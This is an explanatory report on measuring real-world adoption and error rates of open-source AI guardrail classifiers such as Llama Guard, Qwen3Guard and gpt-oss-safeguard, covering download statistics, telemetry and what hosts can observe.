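# Measuring the real-world adoption and field performance of open-source AI guardrails

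## What is an open-source guardrail, and what counts as using one?

An AI guardrail is software, separate from a language model, that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it and can block, change or flag what it finds. Companies add guardrails to chatbots and other products built on large language models, which generate text in reply to text. Most guardrails rely on a safety classifier, a second and usually much smaller model that labels content as safe or unsafe and often names the kind of harm. An open-source guardrail is one whose code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. If only the weights are public, "open-weight" is the more exact term.

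Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and OpenAI all release such classifiers for free. Availability alone is weak evidence of use, since a company can download a guardrail and never run it, or run it on every message without disclosing it. Estimates of how many products use these tools, and of how often the tools classify real messages correctly, depend heavily on what counts as use and what counts as an error.

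### One message through a product

Suppose a customer types a message into a bank's chatbot. The application first runs an input check on the message. If that finds no problem, the main model drafts a reply, which the customer sees only if it passes an output check. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement for NVIDIA's toolkit of the same name.

When a check raises a flag, the product's own code determines what happens next. It can block the message and show a standard refusal, rewrite part of the reply (for example, to remove a phone number), or let everything through and log the flag. The check can also run without delaying the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes running an internal classifier alongside the conversation in some cases, so that the user gets a quick reply and the company can still intervene if the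 classifier flags something, though the user may have read the reply by then.

A guardrail is separate from the main model's safety training. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and that training comes with the model, whereas whoever builds the application can add, edit or remove a guardrail without changing the model. The two are easy to confuse from outside, since a product may rarely give harmful answers mostly because of its model's training. In a test that Rebedea and colleagues ran with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the model alone blocked 93% of harmful prompts. Adding input and output checks raised that to nearly 99%, but the checks also blocked 2% of harmless requests.

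### What a classifier receives and returns

Meta's Llama Guard follows the usual pattern. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a template for Llama Guard 4 in which the application fills in whose message to judge (the user's or the main model's), a list of harm categories, and the conversation. The fourteen default categories include violent crimes, defamation, specialized advice, elections and the abuse of code-running tools. The conversation ends with the user's message for an input check, and also includes the main model's reply for an output check, so that the classifier can judge the reply in the context of the question. The classifier then returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a line of category codes such as "S1,S2".

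That one word is based on a probability. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue entry for an earlier version, describes how to use the probability of the answer's first word as a score for "unsafe" and set a threshold for it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more innocent ones. PolicyLM, from the firm Musubi, returns a probability for each category instead of words. In the sample code on Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, a hosting company's page for an early version, a question about making a bomb at home scores 0.91 for overall harm and 0.44 for violence. The model comes with a standard threshold of 0.46 for overall harm and a higher one of 0.59 for customers who want fewer false alarms.

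Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial". Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail toolkit has a setting that determines whether controversial content passes, according to the toolkit's page on *Qwen3Guard*. Two companies can therefore run the same weights but block different messages.

They can also write different rules. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier never receives the policy itself but learns from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy written by the developer together with the content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives the example of a question about supplements for lowering cholesterol, which counts as unsafe under the default policy and as safe under a custom policy that permits general health advice.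 Whether content is harmful, and whether a verdict is an error, therefore depends on the policy being applied.

In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak reports that the vast majority of models added in 2026 to the community run by ROOST, a nonprofit that builds and shares open safety tools, accept a custom policy. Ponak calls it an open question whether these models follow the policy faithfully, and Baseten cautions that PolicyLM-1B responds mostly to the content it is checking, so editing a single rule may not change the verdict.

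### The main families, and the toolkits that call them

Most of these classifiers have between half a billion and 20 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. The details below are current as of December 2026. They cover the families that appear most often in comparisons such as *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) and *BELLS-O* (2026), plus the newer PolicyLM. B stands for billion parameters and M for million.

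| Family | Maker | Latest version | Size | Terms | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 4 (April 2025) | 12B | Llama 4 Community License | Harm in text and images, prompts and replies |
| Prompt Guard | Meta | 2 | 22M, 86M | Open weights | Attempts to override a model's instructions |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2 for images, 1 for text | 4B; 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma terms of use | Harm in images; harm in prompts and replies |
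| Granite Guardian | IBM | 4.1 (April 2026) | 8B | Apache 2.0 | Harm, invented facts, custom criteria |
| Nemotron safety models | NVIDIA | 3.5 Content Safety (June 2026) | 4B | OpenMDW-1.1 and Gemma terms | Harm in text and images, custom policies |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3Guard (2025) | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Apache 2.0 | Safe, controversial or unsafe; can check a reply as it forms |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | WildGuard (2024) | 7B | Open weights | Harmful prompts, harmful replies, refusals |
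| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | 20B, 120B | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Text against a developer's own policy, with reasoning |
| PolicyLM | Musubi | 1.7B (October 2026) | 1.7B | Open weights | A 0–1 score per category of a custom policy |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with few conditions, while Meta and Google attach their own terms. NVIDIA's model also carries Google's terms because NVIDIA built it on Google's Gemma. A new version doesn't always replace the old one. IBM presents Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3, but Google built ShieldGemma 2 only to label images, so a company that wants ShieldGemma for text still needs the first version. PolicyLM is the newest model. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, promote it for live chat, where models that write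 out their verdicts take seconds per check.

A classifier has no effect until other code calls it and acts on the result. Toolkits supply that code. NeMo Guardrails runs between the user and the main model and applies rules the developer writes in a small language called Colang. Guardrails AI, a Python toolkit from a company of the same name, runs checks called validators on inputs and outputs. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail converts the outputs of different classifiers into a common true-or-false field.

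The number of toolkit users is therefore a poor estimate of the number of classifier users. The first release of NeMo Guardrails used a general-purpose language model for moderation and needed no dedicated classifier, and a programmer can call Llama Guard directly without a toolkit. Products that use the same classifier may also run different versions of it. Any-guardrail's page on *Llama Guard* covers only Llama Guard 3. The toolkit leaves out version 4, which depends on image software that the toolkit does not install, so a product that uses Llama Guard through Any-guardrail runs the older model.

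### Three ways to run one

A company can run the classifier on its own servers. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses open-weight models for this reason, to control the hardware and where each check runs. But most current classifiers need a graphics processor to respond at a usable speed, and on an ordinary processor a check takes on the order of seconds, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Smaller models need less hardware. Mistral's Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, fits on a single consumer graphics card.

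The company can instead send each message to a hosted API, where another firm runs the model and returns the verdict. DeepInfra offers *Llama Guard 4 12B* this way, and Microsoft offers *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. Researchers mix the two approaches. *BELLS-O* accessed Llama Guard 4 through one hosting firm and gpt-oss-safeguard through another, and ran ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian on rented machines.

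The remaining route is a cloud gateway, a service that carries all the traffic between a company's applications and the models they call. An administrator turns on the guardrail in the gateway's settings, the gateway's operator runs the classifier, and the company's programmers may never learn which model the classifier is.

The choice also determines who has the evidence. A company that runs everything itself may be the only one with a log. A hosting firm can count the requests it receives, and a gateway operator can in principle see how many customers have turned the checks on and how much of their traffic goes through them.

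### Five steps of adoption

"Use" can mean anything from a file on a laptop to a working barrier in front of every customer. Five steps separate the cases:

1. Downloaded: someone has fetched the code or the weights.
2. Integrated: the product's code contains a call to the guardrail.
3. Switched on: the guardrail checks real users' messages.
4. Allowed to block: its verdict can stop or change a message without waiting for a person.
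5. Applied to a known share of traffic: the company knows its coverage, meaning the fraction of all messages that the guardrail checks.

An invented furniture retailer, Tansley, has a customer-service chatbot. In March an engineer downloads Qwen3Guard to try it out. Tansley's build system then downloads the files again every night, so one team's experiment produces hundreds of downloads. In April the engineer reaches step two by adding code that can send each customer message to the classifier, behind a setting that stays off. In staff trials, the classifier flags questions about how to kill woodworm and which varnish fumes are poisonous. The engineer moves to another team, nobody rewrites the policy, and the setting is still off two years later. Anyone who counted downloads or read Tansley's code would list the company as a user, even though the guardrail has never checked a customer's message.

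If Tansley had switched the classifier on and only logged its verdicts, it would have reached step three. Stopping there can be sensible. Baseten advises customers to send PolicyLM's flags to human review rather than act on them automatically, because the model produces both false positives and false negatives. OpenAI likewise lets developers decide how, "if at all", to use gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts. Public association with a guardrail's maker is weaker evidence of use than any of the steps. Meta's *Llama Protections* lists Dropbox, Intel and Oracle among its partners, but this does not establish that any of them has even downloaded Llama Guard.

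The last step is demanding. Meta recommends checking all inputs and outputs, but Ponak observes that companies often decide based on cost whether to run a filter on every call or only on a sample. A company can also miss an entire channel. For example, a retailer might block messages on its website but forget to do so in its phone app. If the app carries 40% of the messages, coverage is 60%, but the retailer won't know that unless it has counted the messages in each channel.

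### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 messages reach a guardrail, and that careful readers later judge 10 of them harmful under the policy in force.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

For example, a classifier might check 100 messages, 10 of them harmful, and flag 8 of the harmful messages and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Prevalence, the share of all messages that are harmful, is then 10%. Recall, the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, is 80%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it flags, is 10%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 8 of 17, or about 47%.

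With a false positive rate of 10%, more than half of the flags in this example are wrong, and that share rises as harmful messages become rarer. If the guardrail covered only 60% of a product's traffic and harmful messages were spread evenly across it, the guardrail would catch 48% of them instead of 80%.

These figures depend on the classifier's settings as well as the classifier itself. Harsh and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard on a collection in which 54.7% of the items were unsafe. Recall was 84% and precision 69% when they counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting that label as safe lowered recall to 47% and raised precision to 89%. The false positive rate also depends on which harmless items are used to measure it. To estimate that rate for its Nemotron model, NVIDIA ran the model on three ordinary sets of questions about images and assumed that every item was safe. The model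 flagged 0.1% of the items in one set, 3% in another and 6% in the third.

In a deployed product, nobody fills in the table beforehand. Reviewers can calculate precision by reading the 17 flagged messages. To calculate recall, they must also read the other 83, which include the two harmful messages that got through.

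## What do download and usage counts show?

Most open-weight classifiers are available from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. Each model's page normally shows its downloads over the past month. People often use this figure to measure adoption because it is public and easy to compare, but it counts requests for a file, and a single company can make one request or thousands.

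### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder containing the weights, often split into several pieces, and some small files that describe the model's structure. If every file counted, one person who fetched a model in ten pieces would add ten downloads. To avoid this, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. The usual one is config.json, a short settings file that most programs read before they load the weights. Some software libraries set their own rule. For NeMo models, for example, Hugging Face counts requests for files whose names end in .nemo.

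Hugging Face counts every request for a query file as a download, whether it is a GET request, which fetches the file, or a HEAD request, which asks only for details about it. A program that already has the weights may send a HEAD request to check that its copy is up to date, and this raises the count even though no weights are transferred. The user's machine sends no extra information, so the count does not record whether the model ran afterwards.

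Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download. The rules for models don't group downloads this way.

Download counts can also miss a model altogether. The counter stays at zero if users never request a recognised query file, according to a thread on the company's forum, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* The page for *ProbGuard*, a research guardrail that tries to predict early in a reply whether the rest will be unsafe, shows a dash instead of a number and a note that downloads are not tracked. Models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, can be overcounted because each file counts separately, so a user who copies a whole folder of them adds several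 downloads at once.

Hugging Face also provides an all-time download total through its API, and this total can fall. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) reports that the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, dropped from 6.69 million on June 8, 2026 to 6.00 million on June 13. The totals for two other models fell by 8.6% and 3.6% over the same five days. Estimates of daily downloads made by subtracting one day's total from the next can therefore be negative. Hugging Face staff said the drops were a known issue that they were working on.

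### Counts for individual classifiers

The public page shows only a rolling figure, so past counts are available only if someone saved them. Saved copies from summer 2026 give dated figures for three classifiers: Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (from its data record), the smallest Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team (from its model page), and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

| Classifier | Size | Downloads in the past month | Date of the count |
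|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 86M | 4,494,080 | September 9, 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6B | 1,334,225 | June 11, 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120B | 5,595 | August 24, 2026 |

We found no dated count for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, the Nemotron safety models, WildGuard or PolicyLM. The missing counts don't indicate how many people download these models.

Prompt Guard averages about 150,000 downloads a day. To get access, a user must submit a form with their name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and Meta must approve it. It is hard to believe that 150,000 new people do this every day, so most downloads very probably come from accounts that already have access and request the same file repeatedly. The same record lists only 31 public demo applications that use the model.

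Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* also instructs developers to migrate from this version, which dates from July 2024, to the newer release. The 4.5 million monthly downloads don't show whether many companies still run the old classifier on live traffic or whether old test scripts that nobody has updated fetch it every night.

Downloads of the three models also fall as model size increases. Prompt Guard, the smallest, has about 800 times as many downloads as gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of downloads of leading open language models, describes the same pattern among general-purpose models. It reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and developers load it more often in automated tests. Model size therefore partly determines how guardrails rank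 by raw downloads.

To correct for this, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's total downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same number of days after release. Among models of 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-ranked total is about 500,000 after 30 days. Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model, had 2.4 million by then, so it scores 4.8. The metric would suit guardrails if they were compared with other safety classifiers, since even the most popular classifier might trail the most popular chat models of its size.

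OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard-120b from gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model of the same size that had been downloaded 37.8 million times by May 23, 2026. Even spread over a full year, that is more than 3 million downloads a month, over 500 times the classifier's monthly figure of 5,595. Few of those who download the large general model therefore seem to download the matching classifier too. They may instead use the 20-billion-parameter version, another maker's classifier or a hosted copy, none of which would be counted in the 5,595.

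### Five hundred servers, counted two ways

Two hypothetical firms, Arden and Brock, each run the same safety classifier on 500 servers. Arden's engineers download the weights once and build them into the server image, the template the firm uses to start all its servers. Each of Brock's servers downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it starts, and Brock starts 500 servers a day.

| | Arden | Brock |
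|---|---|---|
| Servers running the classifier | 500 | 500 |
| Raw downloads, days 1–30 | 1 | 15,000 |
| Downloads if each user counts once a day, days 1–30 | 1 | 30 |
| Raw downloads, days 31–60 | 0 | 15,000 |

By the second month, Arden no longer appears in the public count, although its guardrail works exactly as before. Counting each user once a day reduces Brock's lead from 15,000 to 30, but Arden's total stays at zero. The figure of 30 also assumes that all of Brock's servers log in with one account. If they connect without logging in and from different internet addresses, a counter may record them as 500 separate users, which would bring the figure back to 15,000.

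Neither total depends on how many messages the guardrail checks. Arden may screen ten million customer messages a day, while Brock's 500 servers may belong to a test system that no customers use.

In practice, download counts both understate and overstate use. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment can count as a single download if its owner keeps a local copy, and that cloud services storing their own copies have the same effect. They also warn that bots, automated tests and repeated fetches inflate the totals, particularly for small models. This warning is quite relevant to safety classifiers.

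### How researchers clean the data

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to remove repeated downloads. It uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, and four of its nine authors work at the company. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models account for 97.6% of all downloads.

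Even after this, old models had implausibly high counts. Longpre and colleagues blame outdated software that keeps loading models nobody meaningfully uses. Their example is vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Its automated tests download OPT-125M, a small model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses. To remove such traffic, the researchers limited many of their rankings to downloads made when the model was less than a year old.

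For safety classifiers, the daily limit is a clear improvement, but the one-year window is more doubtful. It would reduce Prompt Guard's September 2026 figure from 4.49 million downloads to zero, because the model was then more than two years old. Some of those downloads surely shouldn't count. But Longpre and colleagues justify the window by saying that a better or more efficient version of a model typically appears well within a year, and guardrails often don't follow that schedule. Llama Guard 4, for example, has had no successor since April 2025. A bank that has tuned a classifier's thresholds to its own policy also has good reason to keep using it. A one-year window would exclude this continued use along with downloads by scripts people have forgotten about, and the public data offer no way to separate the two.

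Researchers must also decide which model a download counts toward, because many guardrails are adapted versions of general-purpose models. For instance, NVIDIA describes one of its safety classifiers as a tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues count downloads of an adapted model toward the model it came from. That makes sense for a study of which companies dominate open AI, but it would count a download of NVIDIA's guardrail as a download of Meta's chat model.

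Downloads are also hard to total because each copy of a model has its own counter. The software company Red Hat hosts a copy of IBM's *granite-guardian-hap-125m*, a small classifier for hate speech, abuse and profanity, and that copy had 172 downloads in a month. Other sites keep separate totals. On LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, the page for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b listed about 8,200 downloads as of August 30, 2026. According to Longpre and colleagues, three groups that repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. To get a full count for one classifier, someone would have to find all its copies and add up their downloads without counting anyone twice.

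Longpre and colleagues call download figures "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend them for broad trends and relative popularity. Following that advice, someone who saved the monthly counts regularly could use them to judge whether interest in small guard models is growing, but not to estimate how many products run one.

### Do downloads rise and fall with use?

Comparing download counts with data closer to actual use is one way to test them as a proxy. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from applications to many hosted models, records how many tokens (short pieces of text) each model processes. Unlike a download, a token total is evidence that a model ran.

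Longpre and colleagues decided against relying on OpenRouter's data. They argue that its selection of models and its user base are limited, and that its figures are skewed towards models that developers cannot access through an API elsewhere. Lambert and Brand do use OpenRouter's token data, alongside downloads, and conclude that all available usage data are "strongly correlated" with Hugging Face downloads and show the same trends.

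Download and usage counts agree much more closely for whole regions than for individual makers. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025 and took a large lead on OpenRouter at about the same time. Meta ranked second in total downloads in March 2026, with 476 million, yet its share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the tokens by January 2026 without a comparable rise in downloads. Part of the mismatch comes from the data, because OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten busiest open models each month. Meta's "zero" therefore means that none of its models made the top ten.

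Downloads are an even less trustworthy measure for Meta's classifiers than for its chat models. Lambert and Brand wanted to follow technical progress, and they explain that small, specialised models such as classifiers can dominate download numbers while contributing little to it. They therefore limited their collection of about 1,500 models to those that generate text. This excludes Prompt Guard, which outputs a score for each label, but Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard-Gen would qualify under this rule because they write their verdicts as text. Some guard models may be among the 1,500, but none appears in Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes.

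Their concern about small classifiers looks justified. The tenth-ranked model below one billion parameters had 11.8 million total downloads by May 2026. At its September download rate, Prompt Guard would reach that total in less than three months. If the study had included Prompt Guard, the classifier might well have ranked among the leading small models, even though Meta wants developers to replace it.

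The correlation that Lambert and Brand report thus rests mainly on general-purpose models, and it may be weaker for guardrails. Developers often cannot run a large chat model locally, so they use a service like OpenRouter. A guardrail is small enough to run on a company's own hardware, and a company that screens private messages may prefer to keep them there, as *Persona Guardrail* does. The guardrail's downloads might then appear on Hugging Face, but its checks would not be included in OpenRouter's token count. A direct test would need download and token counts for the same set of guard models over the same months.

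### Token counts and package counts

OpenRouter lists guard models, including a free version of Llama Guard 4, whose page also refers visitors to Llama Guard 3. No published token count turned up for either model, and the monthly series that Lambert and Brand received would include a guard model only if it ranked among the ten most used open models on the service.

Even a good token count would be an imperfect measure of how many customer messages a classifier checks. It would include tokens from researchers' tests, and the number of tokens processed per message varies. For example, a classifier that reads a 100-token message with a 400-token list of harm categories processes 500 tokens, while one that reads the same message with a 1,900-token company policy processes 2,000. If both check the same number of such messages, the second will appear to be used four times as much. A count of requests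 would better measure the number of checks, and hosting firms could produce one.

For the toolkits that call the classifiers, such as NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, the nearest equivalent is the number of package installs. No dated count turned up for either toolkit or for any-guardrail. Install counts can also include automated installs, as they do for a much more common package, the library that programs use to fetch models from Hugging Face. Its page on pepy.tech, *huggingface-hub*, lists 256.2 million downloads in a 30-day period around May 2026 and 2.91 billion since its release, and labels these totals as including "CI traffic". CI, or continuous integration, means testing software automatically whenever someone changes the code. Each test may install every package from scratch, so a team of five developers can generate hundreds of installs a week.

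The site also splits downloads by version, which is more informative. Version 0.36.2 of the library accounted for 14.7% of downloads in the past quarter, more than twice the share of the next most popular version, 1.14.0, although the library had by then reached version 1.16.1. A similar breakdown for a guardrail toolkit could show whether many users stay on an old release and so miss later fixes. It still would not show whether an application calls the toolkit after installing it, or which classifier, if any, the toolkit calls.

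### The logs that publishers can buy

The company that publishes a model can get more detailed download data than the public. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans get a dashboard and a file of daily downloads for each of their models, but these figures still count the same user repeatedly. Customers on the more expensive Enterprise Plus plan can buy an add-on that exports a log with one line for every download-related request.

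Each line of the log gives the time of the request, its type (GET or HEAD), the server's response, the model's name, the country and region the request came from, and the "user agent", a short text that software sends to identify itself. Instead of the user's name, the log has a scrambled code for their account or, if they did not log in, their internet address. The code is the same each time, so the publisher can recognise a returning user, but nobody can turn it back into an identity. Hugging Face leaves the analysis to the publisher.

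With such a log, Meta could remove the HEAD requests from Prompt Guard's 4.5 million downloads, count the distinct accounts, and check how many return every day for months. Brock would appear as one account with 500 requests a day, rising and falling with the number of servers it starts. A nightly build system like Tansley's would appear at the same hour each night. These patterns would only suggest how the model is being used, because a large test system can look much like a large product and the log doesn't record what happens after the file is delivered.

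The access form requires everyone who wants Prompt Guard to state an affiliation, so Meta could count the organisations whose staff have asked for it. Meta can't match those organisations to the requests in the log because of the scrambled codes, so it would still not know which ones come back every day.

Companies that download models get little information about their own downloads. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows an organisation's administrators how much data each member has downloaded in total and when they last downloaded something, but not which models or files. A security team that wanted to know which colleagues had downloaded Llama Guard would have to check the company's own systems.

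The request log therefore helps mostly with overcounting. The publisher can use it to reduce Brock's 15,000 downloads to one persistent user, which is closer to the truth than either 15,000 or 30. Arden has a single entry in the log, from the day an engineer downloaded the weights, and the publisher cannot distinguish it from the many entries left by people who tried the model once and deleted it.

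## What can a guardrail's maker see after someone else installs it?

A file of model weights cannot transmit data. Once Arden's engineers have built a classifier into their server image, its maker can learn more about it only from the software that runs the model, a company that hosts it, or Arden.

The table compares what five parties can normally observe.

| Party | Who uses it | Volume of checks | Flag rate | Whether flags are correct | Resulting harm |
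|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | People who asked for access, if there is a form | No | No | No | Only if someone reports it |
| Download site | Accounts or internet addresses that fetch files | No, only downloads | No | No | No |
| Cloud or API host | The paying account | Yes, for its own customers | In principle, by counting verdicts | Only if it keeps messages and reviews them | Rarely |
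| Company running the product | Yes | Yes, if it keeps logs | Yes, if it logs verdicts | Only for messages that people review | Partly, through complaints and investigations |
| Public | Only companies that disclose it | Occasional totals | Only if a company publishes it | Only if a company publishes it | Only publicised incidents |

The maker of a toolkit can learn more than the maker of a model, because a toolkit is a program and can send back usage data, known as telemetry.

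### Toolkits and serving software that report back

NVIDIA announced anonymous usage reporting for NeMo Guardrails in version 0.22.0, dated May 22, 2026 in GitPedia's copy of the project's changelog, *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026). According to NVIDIA's *Telemetry*, the toolkit sends one message when an application sets up its guardrails and another every ten minutes until the program stops. Each message includes the toolkit's version, the operating system, the types of check in use (such as input and output) and the number of rules the developer has written. It also names the active built-in checks, from a list of 24 that includes Llama Guard.

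NVIDIA can therefore learn that a running program has a Llama Guard check configured, which is better evidence of use than a download. But the messages exclude model names, prompts, token counts and all figures about individual requests. A program that runs all day sends NVIDIA 144 messages, one every ten minutes, whether it checks ten million customer messages or none. If Tansley's engineer had used NeMo Guardrails and the application had loaded it at start-up, NVIDIA would have received these messages for two years while the retailer's setting stayed off.

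Counting companies is harder still, because each running process gets a random ID that it loses when it restarts. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.telemetry*, a reference for the code, explains that a server's worker processes also get their own IDs, so one server with eight workers can look like eight installations. The toolkit sends nothing when it detects an automated test, which removes a major source of noise found in download counts.

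A company that hosts its own classifier may run it on vLLM, which also reports usage by default. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* gives a sample message that lists the cloud provider, graphics card, software version and the model's architecture, or general design. vLLM's code then sends a short message every ten minutes. The architecture doesn't show whether a model is a guardrail. According to Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b*, Llama Guard 3 is the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B with further training for safety classification, so the two would look the same in that field.

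The sample message is also labeled "production", although its model belongs to the same OPT family as the small model that vLLM's automated tests download. The label comes from a setting on the user's machine and is poor evidence that a product has customers.

Still, vLLM's telemetry would correct part of the error in Arden's download count. If Arden served its classifier with vLLM and let the servers connect to the internet, vLLM's maintainers would receive regular messages from 500 processes, whereas Hugging Face had counted one download. The maintainers could not tell that the processes ran a guardrail, or tell from the IDs that all the processes belonged to one firm. If Arden restarted every server nightly, the new IDs created at each restart would total 15,000 in 30 days, though the maintainers could still count about 500 active IDs in any ten-minute period.

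Guardrails AI has given up much of what it could once observe. *In-Application*, an earlier set of its instructions, required users to get an API key before installing a validator and offered to run larger models on the company's servers. *Migrating to 0.11.0* gives August 6, 2026 as the final cutoff for both the private validator registry and those servers. Validators are now ordinary packages on PyPI, the public store for Python software. *API keys are no longer required* confirms that users need no account and that the software ignores old keys.

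Guardrails AI still collects anonymous metrics. Its command reference shows that they are on by default in the configuration command, but does not list what they contain. The company's *Introduction* describes running that command as optional, and does not specify whether the software sends metrics if a user skips it.

| | NeMo Guardrails | Guardrails AI | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | Yes, in the configuration command | Yes |
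| What it sends | Versions, system, types of check, names of built-in checks | Anonymous metrics, with no published list of fields in the command reference | Version, hardware, cloud provider, model architecture |
| How often | At set-up, then every 10 minutes | Not specified | At start-up, then every 10 minutes |
| How to turn it off | An environment variable or a "do not track" file | The option `--disable-metrics` | An environment variable or a "do not track" file |

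NeMo Guardrails and vLLM both check `DO_NOT_TRACK`, an environment variable (a setting that programs read from the machine they run on). A company that sets it in its standard server image turns off usage reporting in both.

### Names on an access form

Some makers collect usernames and email addresses before people can download their models. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes how a maker can require people to request access and share these details, and can add further questions. The Llama Guard 3 models have such a gate, according to any-guardrail's page on *Llama Guard*. *AraGuard-E4B*, a safety classifier for Arabic and English, also has one.

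Hugging Face grants this access to individuals, not organisations. Meta might therefore see that someone with a bank's email address requested Llama Guard in March, but not whether the bank deployed the model, rejected it after a week of tests, or forgot about it when that person left. Ten requests from one firm could come from ten product teams, or from one team whose members each wanted access. An engineer who signs up with a private address can supply the weights for 500 servers without the employer's name appearing on the list. A customer who uses a hosted copy may never see the form.

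The maker has an address for each person on the list, so it could still survey them on whether the model was ever used in a product.

### What keeps a running guardrail out of sight

Many companies block their servers from making outside connections. NeMo Guardrails tries to send each message only once, waiting up to five seconds. vLLM also ignores failed attempts, so neither program's maintainers can tell a blocked server from one that does not exist.

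An opt-out has the same effect. NeMo Guardrails then makes no telemetry requests at all, so NVIDIA can't count the opt-outs or estimate what share of installations it is missing. The missing installations are unlikely to be a random sample. In *Telemetry Collection in Enterprise Deployments*, a post on a forum for another AI serving program, luigibytes asked how to turn off all telemetry for a healthcare company, where it was "likely a hard no" from the security team. Hospitals and banks have strong reasons both to run guardrails and to block telemetry. Any charts NVIDIA may eventually publish of its most-used safety features could badly underrepresent such users.

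Whether a program reports its usage can also depend on how a company starts it. According to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, its Text Generation Inference program, an alternative to vLLM, reports usage only when it runs inside Docker, a common system for packaging software.

Copies under other names are also hard for a guardrail's maker to track. Hugging Face hosts a copy of Llama Guard 4 posted by project-free-llama. It also hosts tengsnake's *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4*, a compressed version that stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Access requests for a copy go to whoever posted it, and if that account doesn't require them, nobody collects downloaders' names. A company can also rename the files on its own servers, and then even its staff may struggle to find every product that uses the model.

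Wrapper software can hide which classifier is in use. For example, when NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit calls Guardrails AI, the toolkit's telemetry includes the label "guardrails_ai" but not the validator's name. That validator may in turn send the text to a classifier at an address the deploying company chose. If a developer instead calls Llama Guard from custom rules, NVIDIA may receive only the number of those rules, because the toolkit never sends their names or contents.

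### What a host can count

A company that uses a hosted classifier is visible to the hosting firm even if it turns off all telemetry. Cloudflare's instructions for Llama Guard 3 put the customer's account ID in the address of every request. Cloudflare charges $0.484 per million input tokens and $0.03 per million output tokens, so it has to know how much each customer uses.

Cloudflare also lists the model as having "zero data retention", which generally means a promise not to keep the customer's messages or the model's replies. This protects users, but it also leaves the host with nothing to review if it later needs to check whether the flags were correct.

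A host might nevertheless be able to estimate the flag rate from billing data, because Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdict includes a category code that makes it longer than the "safe" verdict. If a safe verdict took two tokens and an unsafe one took five, an average of 2.3 tokens per check would mean the classifier had flagged 10% of messages. There is no evidence that any host makes this calculation.

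Each host sees only its own customers. DeepInfra, one such host, sells Llama Guard 4 separately for $0.18 per million tokens. A host that receives requests through a service like OpenRouter may not know which product they came from. Measuring total hosted use would require figures from every host, and a request that one company passes to another should be counted only once.

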